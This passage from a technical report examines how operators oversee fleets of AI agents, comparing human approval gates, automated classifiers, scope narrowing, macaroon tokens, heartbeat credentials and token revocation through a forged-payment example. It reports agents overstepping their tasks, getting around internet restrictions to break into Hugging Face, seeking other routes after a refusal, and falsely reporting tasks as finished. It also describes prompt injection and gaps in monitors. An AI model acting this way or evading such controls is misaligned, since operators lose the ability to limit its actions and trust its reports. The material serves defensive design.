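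Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as one that showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

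Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, gave them coding work and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study measured. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a point that a reviewer handling one request a minute would reach in less than an hour.

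Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer, so independent researchers should repeat the study. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who plans to have staff approve requests all day. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the 200-agent fleet would produce about five harmful requests in an eight-hour shift. At the testers' average rate, human reviewers would probably stop at most one.

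Some experienced users instead let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, presents Anthropic usage data showing that new users interrupt Claude in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. The Decoder reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. This kind of supervision works for code, which a developer can usually restore. It would not work for a payment that has already left the bank, or for 200 agents, which are too many for one person to watch.

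The evidence is strongest against asking people to approve everything. It is weaker against a gate that sends an accountable manager a few large payments a day, because none of these experiments tested that arrangement. Supporters of approval gates have four main ways to make them more like it.

### Ways to reduce the load

The simplest approach is to sort actions into risk tiers and send only the highest tier to a person. If 5% of the 600 hourly requests qualify, one reviewer can spend a minute on each and have half of every hour free. But a dangerous action mistakenly placed in a lower tier runs without anyone seeing it. Yan built software in which a language model sorts tools by their likely consequences, and simulated rules meant to block whole categories of tools. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools in those categories. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to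 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

Operators can also group approvals, so that a manager approves a plan or a batch of payments once. People may read a plan more carefully than the fortieth prompt of the day, but they can miss a forged deposit among nineteen genuine ones. By default, LangChain's software groups all the calls from one model turn and requires the answers in the same order, but LangChain now recommends separate requests for new agents. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's guide *Human in the loop* describes an option to approve a tool for the rest of a run. An approval for one deposit could then cover later ones that the manager never saw. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat them as a lasting preference.

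Automated first review has the best results so far. A classifier, in this case a language model, judges each action, lets the safe ones run and blocks or escalates the rest. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. The human testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, which would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. Hossain and colleagues tested a different monitor, which tracks where information came from. It reduced the malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 52 of 120 to 6 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another.

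Both systems have gaps. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of Claude overstepping a user's request. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. If all 200 agents use the same classifier, they share its gaps, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it against every agent. The monitor depends on complete records. When Hossain and colleagues removed some of the records, its detection rate for violations that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%, and blocking uncertain cases let only 77% of legitimate runs finish. The manufacturer would have incomplete records whenever work passed to D's company.

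Automated review can also make the remaining human reviewers less careful. They may assume that anything that reaches their screen has already passed a test. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's judgement without checking it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could have this effect, and recommend inserting deliberate errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

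Fewer approval requests do not guarantee better decisions. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their instructions. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions first, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Group | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
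|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model reviewed first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to a person, but people approved 46% of those requests. The group with standing rules set 81% of them to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it was asked about. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since calling the airport to confirm a flight does little harm. Selection may also explain part of the difference, because anyone who chose "never" saw no requests in that category. But no group blocked much more than half of the actions it had not asked for.

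Finally, an operator can let low-risk actions run and have someone review a random sample afterwards. This produces a steady workload and can reveal that a whole category belongs in a higher tier, but it often misses rare events. If a reviewer checks one action in twenty, a single bad action has a 95% chance of going unreviewed, and there must be 14 bad actions before the reviewer is more likely than not to see one. Any money has also been sent by the time of the review, so sampling suits mistakes that someone can correct.

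Operators also need to check their reviewers. An operator may later want the approval log as legal evidence of oversight, but the log doesn't record whether anyone read the requests. Anthropic's experiment suggests a better test, in which the operator occasionally adds an obviously dangerous request to the queue and counts how many reviewers refuse it. Approving a test request must never trigger a real payment. If most reviewers approve the test request, the operator should send them fewer requests or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

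## The case for narrowing an agent's scope while it runs

Approval gates take people's attention even when every agent is working normally. Supporters of narrowing would save that attention for agents that look suspect. They would keep such an agent running and remove only the authority that has become risky. In the example fleet, the operations manager would remove planning agent A's ability to request deposits while someone phoned the supplier about the new bank details. A could still compare filter prices and ask for quotes.

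### Drifting and hijacked agents

The case for narrowing depends partly on what usually goes wrong. According to the Finnish technology news site ETN, the cybersecurity company Check Point would stop a hijacked agent immediately and automatically. But the company says agents cause trouble far more often without any attacker, by pursuing an assigned task too single-mindedly. An over-eager agent that meets an obstacle may use a forbidden tool, delete files or take data from a source it has no permission to use.

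When an agent departs from its assigned task while its access is still valid, the problem is usually called drift. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research on machine identities, traces drift to changing data, shifts in context and misleading prompts. In an analysis based on a blog post by the authorization software company Cerbos, the group warns that stopping an agent in a hospital or bank can cause a second incident by interrupting a regulated process. In the position paper *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term "authorization-execution gap" for the divergence between what a person intends to authorise and what an agent does.

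Check Point and Cerbos both sell products that restrict agents. The claim that drift is far more common than hijacking is plausible, but ETN gives no figures for it.

When A requests a deposit to an unfamiliar account, the operator may be unable to tell at first whether A is following an attacker's hidden instructions or has accepted a forged invoice as genuine. Removing A's ability to pay prevents the loss in both cases. But if an attacker controls A, it can still do harm with its remaining scope, so the operator should stop A once the evidence suggests that an attacker controls it.

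### Signs of drift

To detect drift, software needs a record of the task to compare with the agent's actions. In the design that Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes, the person who starts a session writes this record in advance. It states the objective, the actions and resources the task needs, and any resources that are off limits. The model cannot change it. With such a record for A, the manufacturer could watch for these signs:

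- A opens something the task does not need, such as staff pay records during an order for filters.
- A takes an unexpected kind of action, such as editing bank details while comparing prices.
- After a refusal, A tries another tool to reach the same result.
- A returns to a file after finishing the subtask that required it.
- A's spending or number of requests is out of proportion to the order.

All of these can have innocent explanations. For example, A may need last year's invoices to judge a quote, even though nobody listed them. Muruaga's software can therefore refuse an action outside the task, allow it with extra logging, or allow it and flag it. He suggests starting with the milder settings and refusing such actions once the task descriptions are good enough.

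### Attenuation and macaroons

Before drift starts, an operator can limit the damage it could do by using attenuation, which keeps each child's scope within its parent's. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists further limits that a parent can add, including a maximum number of later handoffs, an expiry time and a requirement that several people approve.

In Muruaga's version, infrastructure outside the agents calculates the child's scope. The child gets only the resources, actions and classes of data that both its parent's scope and its own role allow. It also inherits every prohibited combination of actions from both. An agent therefore never has more permissions or fewer prohibitions than its parent.

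Macaroons, a token design that researchers mainly at Google published in 2014, build a similar rule into the token itself. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a condition to it, but nobody can remove one. The design uses HMAC, a function that combines a key with some text to produce a short code. Working back from the code to the key is not feasible. If the issuing server has a secret key K, and C adds two conditions before passing the token to payment agent D, the codes are:

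- s₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only supplier 212")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most $4,000")

D receives the identifier, the two conditions and s₂. It can use s₂ as the key for a third condition, but it would need s₁ to drop the $4,000 limit, and it cannot recover s₁. When D presents the token, the server recalculates the codes from K and checks that the last one matches and that the request meets every condition. C can add conditions without contacting the server.

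Attenuation fixes a child's scope at the handoff. If the manager becomes suspicious of D an hour later, it cannot narrow the token D already holds unless that token includes a condition requiring D to obtain fresh proof. Without that condition, the gateway has to apply the new restriction.

### Effective authority along a path

Khan and Syed's distinction between granted scope and effective authority covers this later restriction. An agent can use only what its own grant, its ancestors' grants and the operator's current restrictions all allow:

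E(t) = G(agent) ∩ G(parent) ∩ … ∩ G(first agent) ∩ R(t)

Each G is the scope of one grant on the path, and R(t) is the set of actions that runtime restrictions allow at time t.

Suppose the operations manager grants A permission to read supplier records, write to them and pay. A passes all three permissions to records agent C. C then gives D permission to read the payee's record and to pay. When the manager sees the changed bank details, she cuts C to read only for A's work. The calculations are:

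- C: {read, write, pay} ∩ {read, write, pay} ∩ {read} = {read}
- D: {read, write, pay} ∩ {read, write, pay} ∩ {read, pay} ∩ {read} = {read}

| Agent and work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| C, working for A | read, write, pay | read |
| D, working for A | read, pay | read |
| C, working for B | read, write, pay | read, write, pay |
| D, working for B | read, pay | read, pay |

D can still look up the payee but cannot pay the deposit. It can keep paying billing agent B's invoices, because those payments depend on a different path.

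This works only if D's gateway receives the restriction, since D's token has not changed. The gateway must also have a trustworthy record of the path each request took. Otherwise, C could present A's deposit as work for B and use the finance manager's authority to pay it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's account of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file and overwrote it at a user's request. As a remedy, *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) proposes that authority should follow the request's path, whatever other permissions the agent carrying it out has.

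In Agent-ZTA, Khan and Syed's model, policy also determines which actions a warning affects. In one example, a problem with the first agent in a chain removes the last agent's permission to write but not its permission to read. Warnings can move up the chain too. If agent C reads a malicious file, the gateway can reassess the actions of an earlier agent, A, that depend on C, without treating A as compromised in its other work.

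### A ladder of restrictions

NHI Mgmt Group compares narrowing to a dimmer switch, which reduces an agent's access in stages from full operation to limited tools, read only and no access. An operator should define the stages before an incident. The manufacturer might use this ladder for A:

| Restriction | What changes for A | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limits | It can pay at most $500 a day and make ten requests an hour | Activity is unusually high but looks legitimate |
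| Fewer tools | It cannot edit bank details | It has used one tool outside its task |
| Approval for writes | Every change and payment waits for the manager | It has strayed several times, but the work is urgent |
| Read only | It can look up prices and records | A payment or its source looks false |
| Containment | It can read only approved diagnostic material and cannot delegate | Someone is investigating a possible hijack |

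The last row comes from Khan and Syed, who call it jail mode. They warn that changing a policy label does not isolate a process. The operator also needs a sandbox, an environment that prevents the process from reaching anything outside it.

Muruaga sets ceilings when a session begins, including on the number of irreversible effects and the cost of computing. Anything ancestors have already used counts against a descendant's ceilings, so a long chain cannot reset its allowance.

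Requiring approval for writes brings back human review, but only for suspect agents. The earlier fleet of 200 agents needed 600 minutes of review an hour. If four of those agents were on this step and each still made three requests an hour, a reviewer would need at most 12 minutes an hour.

The right ladder depends on the agent. Agent A can still do useful work with read-only access, but a payment agent would have almost nothing to do. Lower payment limits or required approval would suit the payment agent better.

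### How an agent gets its scope back

Software can safely narrow an agent's scope on its own, but widening it again should require a decision from outside the agent. Muruaga describes a system called Progent that checks whether each proposed policy change reduces or expands what an agent may do. It applies reductions automatically and requires explicit approval for expansions. Approval matters more for expansions because a mistaken one could give an attacker the access they need, whereas a mistaken reduction usually just delays the agent's work.

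In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) applies a stricter version to coding agents. His software, PORTICO, starts an agent with the access its task needs and adds temporary access for particular subtasks. In his example, an agent adding a timeout setting begins with one source file and its test. When the agent needs a second source file, it requests access, which PORTICO grants because the task's written rules allow it. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws that access. The agent still remembers the file's name but can no longer use the temporary permission to open it.

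The agent cannot restore this access by saying that it needs the file again. PORTICO requires a new trusted event, such as a person's approval or the workflow moving to a new phase. An agent's own claim that it has finished a subtask does not count.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. The two performed equally well on the tasks. When agents later tried to reuse expired access, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, while the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test of file writes, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden writes and the comparison system let all six through. These small tests confirm that withdrawal works as designed, but they cannot show how often lingering access causes harm in practice. The tests also relied on task rules that people wrote in advance, and any mistakes in those rules carry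 over to PORTICO.

An approval can restore too much scope if the software applies it beyond the task it was given for. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes a persistent approval in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex saved the beginning of the approved command in a global rules file, without recording the project or the reason for the approval. A later session in another project could run a command that began the same way without asking for approval. A manager who restores A's ability to pay should therefore name the task, supplier and limit.

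Muruaga forbids restoring access within a session, so an operator would have to start a new session to return A's access. This prevents an attacker from talking the system into gradually expanding access. But his software also starts the new session without the record of the agent's earlier actions that it uses to detect dangerous combinations.

### Why the gateway has to enforce the limit

If an operator tries to narrow A's scope by adding "do not make payments" to its prompt, A can still pay. Muruaga cites a competition in which attackers got all 13 leading models tested to follow injected instructions, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% across 272,000 attacks. Even the lowest rate is a problem for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents.

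A gateway checks the request itself, so the restriction holds whatever the model has read. It should run this check immediately before the action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studies cases in which an approval or another agent's result was valid earlier in a run but no longer justifies the action. Bucci and colleagues likewise place the failure of delegated authority at the point when the agent acts, after the authority has been issued. The check adds little delay. In Muruaga's tests on an idle laptop, 99% of decisions took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, excluding network time.

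It still helps to tell the model what it can no longer do. In a four-task comparison of two interfaces with the same enforcement, PORTICO blocked 84 forbidden requests when the model saw a broad set of options and 67 when it saw a narrower set. No forbidden action succeeded with either interface.

### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Narrowing one permission may leave a dangerous combination of others in place. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, adds public data, writes a summary and emails it to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every step, but the email reveals confidential pay. In the example fleet, C might read suppliers' bank details for A, and A might include them in an ordinary request for a quote. Removing A's permission to pay would not prevent this.

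One system attaches a list of permitted destinations to each piece of data. If salary data may only appear on a screen and public data may also go into emails, a summary of both may only appear on a screen. Combining data can shorten the list of destinations but never lengthen it. The system sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any call that would send data to a destination not on the data's list.

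Jiang and colleagues tested it on 82 tasks with five models, running each task three times. Without the software, between 25% and 68% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, no more than 4.8% succeeded, and agents still completed at least 96% of legitimate tasks. In replays of recorded runs with GPT-5.1, the software blocked 59.5% of attacks, while simplified models of two earlier defences, Fides and PFI, blocked 16.1% and 10.1%. Jiang and colleagues did not test the complete Fides and PFI systems, so these figures compare the basic rules.

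The results depended heavily on the descriptions of what each tool does and where its data may go. With descriptions written by experts, the software blocked every attack in one test and let all legitimate tasks finish. With naive descriptions, it blocked 27.3% of attacks and stopped half the legitimate tasks. It also missed some attacks that wrote a script to run later or moved data through the computer's command line, because it could not monitor those routes.

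Muruaga tracks combinations of actions instead of data. A gateway can forbid an agent from sending an outside email once any agent in the same chain has read confidential records. His tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace tasks, and inserted a harmful tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The results were:

| Type of attack | Succeeded without the defence | Succeeded with it |
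|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money outside | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

This protection reduced completion of legitimate tasks by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated human approval. Progent, with handwritten policies, also blocked every attempt to send data or money outside, and it reduced task completion slightly less. On that measure, the test gives no reason to prefer Muruaga's more elaborate design.

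A list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. In another benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. Even with the full list, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded. The forged deposit is an attack of this kind, because paying a supplier is allowed and only the account is wrong. The manager therefore still has to check the account or remove A's ability to pay.

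Limits that work for each agent can also fail for a fleet. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with a budget of 100 that produces two successors, each with the same budget. Neither exceeds its parent's limit, but together they can spend 200. The paper's protocol makes successors divide whatever remains of the budget. The manufacturer could apply the same rule to child agents by keeping one running total for everything the operations manager authorised.

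### Late warnings and false alarms

Narrowing cannot recover money an agent has already sent. Khan and Syed assume that another system detects the problem, and they set no limit on how long detection may take. The operator can reduce the possible loss by enforcing some limits from the start. If A can never pay more than $5,000 an hour, it can send at most $15,000 during a problem that takes three hours to discover.

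A missing warning can also be mistaken for a sign that an agent is safe, so Agent-ZTA denies an action when the security information it needs is absent or out of date. This is prudent for payments, but a fault in the monitoring system could then restrict a large part of a healthy fleet.

False alarms are the strongest argument for narrowing an agent's scope instead of stopping it. In the earlier calculation, a mistaken stop cost $500, and an automatic stop was justified only if it prevented more than $49,500 of harm. If restricting the agent to read-only access prevents the same harm but a mistake costs $50, the threshold falls to $4,950, so the operator can act sooner and on weaker evidence.

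Restrictions that are easy to impose can accumulate, though. If software narrows agents' scope automatically and nobody reviews the results, a month of false alarms could leave much of the fleet unable to do its work. Each restriction needs an owner and a review date.

### Quiet failures and work passed to other agents

An agent that loses a permission may skip the affected step and report that the task is finished. For example, A might tell the manager it has ordered the filters when it has only requested a quote. The gateway should therefore send the manager its own record of each refusal, and the task should stay open until someone confirms that the skipped step is complete or unnecessary.

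Check Point's proposed "agentic steering" compares each planned action with the original assignment, blocks dangerous actions and suggests a safe alternative. The company says that in its own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, while agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did with no security controls. ETN notes that this was a research experiment and gives no numbers, so the result remains a vendor's claim that others need to test.

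Check Point's main example of over-eagerness also shows a weakness in narrowing. The OpenAI agents it cites broke into Hugging Face after getting around restrictions on their internet access. A determined agent may therefore respond to a refusal by looking for another route, which makes complete mediation more important after the operator narrows the agent's scope.

The other route may be through another agent. If A delegates the deposit through a channel that the gateway monitors, the restriction also applies to the agent that receives the task. But A could also write "please pay this invoice" in a file that B reads. B would then request the payment under the finance manager's authority, and the gateway would have no record that the request began with A. While A's scope is narrow, the manufacturer should require approval for any payment based on material that A wrote, even when another agent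 requests it.

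## The case for credentials that expire on their own

Narrowing and revoking both depend on an instruction reaching the gateway that enforces it. The operations manager can withdraw planning agent A's authority at noon, but a gateway that misses the message will still accept A's token at one o'clock. Supporters of automatic expiry propose credentials that stop working within minutes or seconds unless someone renews them. To cut A off, the manufacturer would only have to stop renewing its credentials.

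### Why authority should lapse by default

Revocation messages can go missing because a network link fails, a server restarts before saving the message, or nobody remembers that a particular gateway exists. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that is offline when the operator revokes its ancestor's authority. One of the offline agent's descendants may later present a saved copy of the old grant and still gain access.

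A token that expires on its own can be cut off without a revocation message, because it contains its end time and the gateway checks that against a clock. This is especially useful for payment agent D, which runs at another company. If D holds a five-minute token, D's gateway will refuse it after five minutes even if the two companies' systems have lost contact.

Many agent credentials do not expire on their own. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The analysis found that 53% of the servers relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. The paper also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in the protocol's configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. A static key usually works until someone withdraws it, even if the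 operator has forgotten about it, whereas an expiring credential stops working without anyone having to act.

Expiry cannot detect a problem, though. If an attacker controls A and the issuer keeps renewing A's tokens, even a 30-second lifetime gives no protection. Someone must still notice the forged email and tell the issuer to stop.

### Short-lived tokens and leases

OAuth systems often give an agent two tokens, an access token and a refresh token. The agent sends the access token to the gateway with each call. It sends the refresh token only to the issuing server, to get a new access token. To end the agent's authority, the operator revokes the refresh token and lets the current access token expire.

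*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives typical lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth access tokens and 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates. A design published by the Cloud Security Alliance has a default lifetime of five minutes. An agent with a longer task can renew its token with the same scope or a narrower one, but only a limited number of times.

Short lifetimes fail in a fleet if a child agent's token can outlast its parent's. For example, agent A could hold a five-minute token and give records agent C one that lasts a day. *ACAP* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, forbids this, so every token in a chain expires no later than the one at the top.

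A lease applies the same idea to any right. A server grants the right for a fixed term and takes it back unless the holder renews it. Computer scientists proposed leases in 1989 to keep copies of shared files consistent. The manufacturer could lease C the right to request payments for one minute at a time. But although a gateway can check a signed token by itself, it has to ask the server whether a lease is still running, because the server keeps the record.

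### How many calls a lifetime exposes

An operator can estimate how much an agent could do after the decision to cut it off:

calls at risk = call rate × (token lifetime + propagation delay)

The propagation delay is the time from the manager's decision until the issuer stops renewing. In the worst case, A renews its token just before the decision reaches the issuer, and the new token lasts its full lifetime. If A makes two calls a second and the delay is ten seconds, the results are:

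- 300-second token: 2 × (300 + 10) = 620 calls
- 30-second token: 2 × (30 + 10) = 80 calls

The average is lower. If A renews only when its token runs out, half of the last token's lifetime will remain on average, which gives 320 and 50 calls.

Each agent that holds a token adds to the total. In Deochake's example, a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents and begins producing insecure code. The operator stops the assistant, but the sub-agents have one-hour tokens and keep publishing the code. If each sub-agent makes two calls a second, with the same ten-second delay, together they could make 361,000 calls.

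The formula gives the number of calls but not how harmful each one is. A rate limit at the gateway can therefore help as much as a shorter token lifetime. If D can make only one payment a minute, a 300-second token allows five or six payments and a 30-second token allows one.

### Tying a credential to its parent's heartbeat

Ending A's process normally leaves C's tokens valid. Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, the protocol that Deochake proposes, changes this by making a child's credential depend on regular proof that its parent is still running:

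1. The parent creates a key and a credential for the child. The credential is tied to the parent's heartbeat key.
2. Every few seconds, the parent signs a short message containing the current time period. This is the heartbeat.
3. To make a request, the child combines the latest heartbeat with a random number from the gateway and signs them with its own key.
4. The gateway checks both signatures and confirms that the heartbeat comes from the right parent. It refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old.

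The gateway needs only a clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key, so it can do all this without contacting a central server. In a longer chain, it checks signatures for every level.

When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop, and the child can keep working only until its last one is too old. Deochake proves this limit on the time that remains:

W ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε

Here Wmax is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δh is the time between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the gateway's. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every ten seconds. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, the child loses access within 40 seconds, plus any clock error. At two calls a second, the child can make up to 80 calls in those 40 seconds, the same number as with the 30-second token.

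The proof assumes that the gateway received the parent's public key before any loss of contact and that the clocks roughly agree. It also assumes that some other system or person will detect the problem and stop the parent, and that secure hardware protects the parent's signing key. A thief who copied that key could forge heartbeats until the operator sent every gateway a message to reject it, and the protocol is supposed to make such messages unnecessary.

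Secure hardware may not be enough if an attacker controls the parent's software. The protocol lets a parent prepare heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection, so a hijacked parent could have the hardware sign a day's worth and hand them to its children before anyone stops it. To prevent this, the hardware would have to limit how far in advance it signs heartbeats.

Cutting off a single child is also less certain than cutting off all of them. The parent stops sending heartbeats to that child but keeps sending them to its siblings. Because Deochake's heartbeat is identical for every child, the excluded child could keep working if a sibling forwarded one to it.

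### What the heartbeat tests found

Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, ran the benchmarks on one desktop-class computer and used GPT-4o-mini for the tests with real agents. In one test, Deochake killed the orchestrator of five workers while they were making tool calls. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the remaining 44.7 seconds of the test. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. The settings guaranteed a cutoff within 20 seconds. The paper's headline result of zero calls after revocation counts only calls made after the guaranteed cutoff time, so it excludes calls like these 48.

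The cutoff also worked in a hierarchy several levels deep, where all 48 agents below the root lost access within 16 seconds. In another test, a worker followed an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue, but all ten of its calls failed.

Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth by comparing the heartbeat design's 40-second exposure with that of a one-hour token. Against a five-minute certificate, the improvement is 7.5-fold, and a 30-second token would have about the same exposure. The design's real advantage over very short tokens is that agents renew through a parent, so they don't all depend on one central issuer. The heartbeats added only 0.71% to the agents' running time. Deochake checked the proofs by hand and has not tested the protocol across real data centres in different regions.

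### Revoking by message

The alternative to waiting for a token to expire is to tell someone that it is no longer good. Four existing methods do this, but only some of them cancel anything. In the table, the identity provider is the service that logs a company's users in.

| Method | Who sends what to whom | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token revocation | An agent sends its own token to the server that issued it | That token, and often others from the same grant |
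| Token introspection | A gateway sends a token it has received to the issuing server and asks whether it is active | Nothing, but the gateway can refuse a token that is inactive |
| Shared Signals Framework | An identity provider, for example, sends a security notice to systems that subscribe | Whatever the receiving system chooses to end |
| Global Token Revocation | A security tool or identity provider sends a user's identifier to the issuing server | All the user's refresh tokens, and access tokens if possible |

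**OAuth token revocation** is mainly for cleaning up tokens that are no longer needed. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) gives the examples of a user logging out or removing an application. The request must come from the client that received the token. A hijacked agent has no reason to send it, and the operations manager could not use it to cancel C's token without C's login details.

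The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Many access tokens are self-contained, so a gateway can check them without contacting the issuer and will accept them until they expire. Access tokens for ezeep, a cloud printing service, last for up to an hour and cannot be revoked, according to its *Token Revocation* documentation. At Ping Identity, revoking a refresh token ends every token from the same grant, but tokens from another grant need a separate request.

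With token introspection, a revocation can take effect on an agent's next call because the gateway checks the token with the issuer before accepting it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) lets gateways save the answers to reduce the load on the issuer, but they may then act on old information. A saved answer prolongs exposure, as a token lifetime does. If a gateway reuses an answer for 60 seconds, an agent making two calls a second could make 120 more calls after its token is revoked.

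The gateway also needs a rule for when the issuer doesn't answer. Deochake says that introspection fails open, meaning that calls go through, but a developer can write a gateway that refuses them.

The Shared Signals Framework can send the same notice to many systems at once. It became a final specification in September 2025, after what *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) describes as more than six years of work by tens of companies. The framework handles delivery, and a companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines the notices. One of them, "session revoked", identifies a login session that has ended (OpenID Foundation, *CAEP-Spec*, 2025). The sender can push notices to a receiver, or the receiver can collect them. Delivery does not guarantee that the revocation takes effect. *Revocation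 Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports gateways that still accepted revoked authority after a receiver had stored the notice.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) defines a command, whereas a CAEP notice is information that the receiver may ignore. The command requires the issuing server to cancel all of a user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. The server's reply confirms only that this work has begun, and a later notice of completion is optional.

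The command is too broad for many problems in a fleet because it names a user, not an agent. If the manufacturer sent the operations manager's identifier, the command would revoke the tokens of every agent she had authorised and log her out of all her devices. An attacker who could send the command could lock out a company's staff, so Parecki recommends that the credential used to send it permit nothing else. The draft has no formal standing and expired in August 2026.

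### A mass revocation in August 2025

The Salesloft Drift breach shows how much disruption a large revocation can cause. Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites and connect to other business software. Attackers stole OAuth tokens for those connections and used them to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records. Google's threat researchers found that the thefts began on August 8, 2025, and continued until at least August 18.

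On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application. This stopped Drift's connection to Salesforce for all customers, including those the attackers had not touched, and administrators had to authorise it again. Google then found that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift Email to read a small number of Google Workspace accounts. On August 28, Google revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace. Salesforce disabled its connections to all Salesloft products at about the same time. It restored most of them on September 7 but kept Drift disconnected.

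This case supports both central revocation and automatic expiry. Central revocation ended the access to Salesforce, but only when someone ordered it, 12 days after the thefts began. The revocation at Google came eight days later, because an operator can revoke only the access it knows is at risk. Expiry would have covered the forgotten connections too. But short-lived access tokens do little against a thief who can use a refresh token to get new ones, so refresh tokens also need to expire or require new proof of identity.

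### The price of short lifetimes

Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals and less time to repair a broken issuer. For a fleet of 1,000 agents, each making two calls a second, the trade-off looks like this:

| Token lifetime | Calls at risk per agent | Minimum renewals per second | Longest an agent can work if the issuer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7,220 | 0.3 | 1 hour |
| 5 minutes | 620 | 3.3 | 5 minutes |
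| 30 seconds | 80 | 33 | 30 seconds |

A server can usually handle the extra traffic, since 33 small requests a second is a modest load. Heartbeats add even less. Each is about 168 bytes, so sending one to each of 1,000 agents every ten seconds takes about 17 kilobytes a second.

An outage at the issuer is a bigger problem. With 30-second tokens, a one-minute fault stops every healthy agent in the fleet, and some may be halfway through a job. Heartbeats avoid the central issuer, but every descendant then depends on its parent. If A crashes and takes a minute to restart, C loses its authority to work for A, although nobody intended to revoke it.

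Deochake simulated 100 agents that could tolerate heartbeats up to 30 seconds old. A complete break in delivery stops all the agents after 40 seconds, which Deochake calls unacceptable for mission-critical work. Occasional lost heartbeats do less harm. When the network lost 10% of heartbeats, the gateway wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, and at 30%, it wrongly refused 1.24%.

Most remedies reduce the protection somewhat. A grace period of three extra ten-second intervals lengthens the window from 40 seconds to 70. Heartbeats prepared in advance keep agents working during a fault, but also after the operator stops the parent. Sending heartbeats over two independent routes avoids this trade-off, though the operator has to run both.

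Credentials that expire on their own depend on accurate clocks. A gateway whose clock runs slow accepts them for too long. In Deochake's test, a 30-second lag lengthened the window to 70 seconds. A fast clock makes the gateway refuse healthy agents.

Like a stopped process, an expired token can leave behind the queued jobs and accepted payment orders that Zhu and Wang describe.

### Using expiry and messages together

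An operator can use messages for speed and expiry for the cases in which a message fails. Suppose A holds a five-minute token and makes two calls a second. A revocation message that reaches the gateway in ten seconds limits A to 20 more calls. If one message in a hundred is lost, A makes up to 620 calls in that case. The average is

0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 620 = 26 calls

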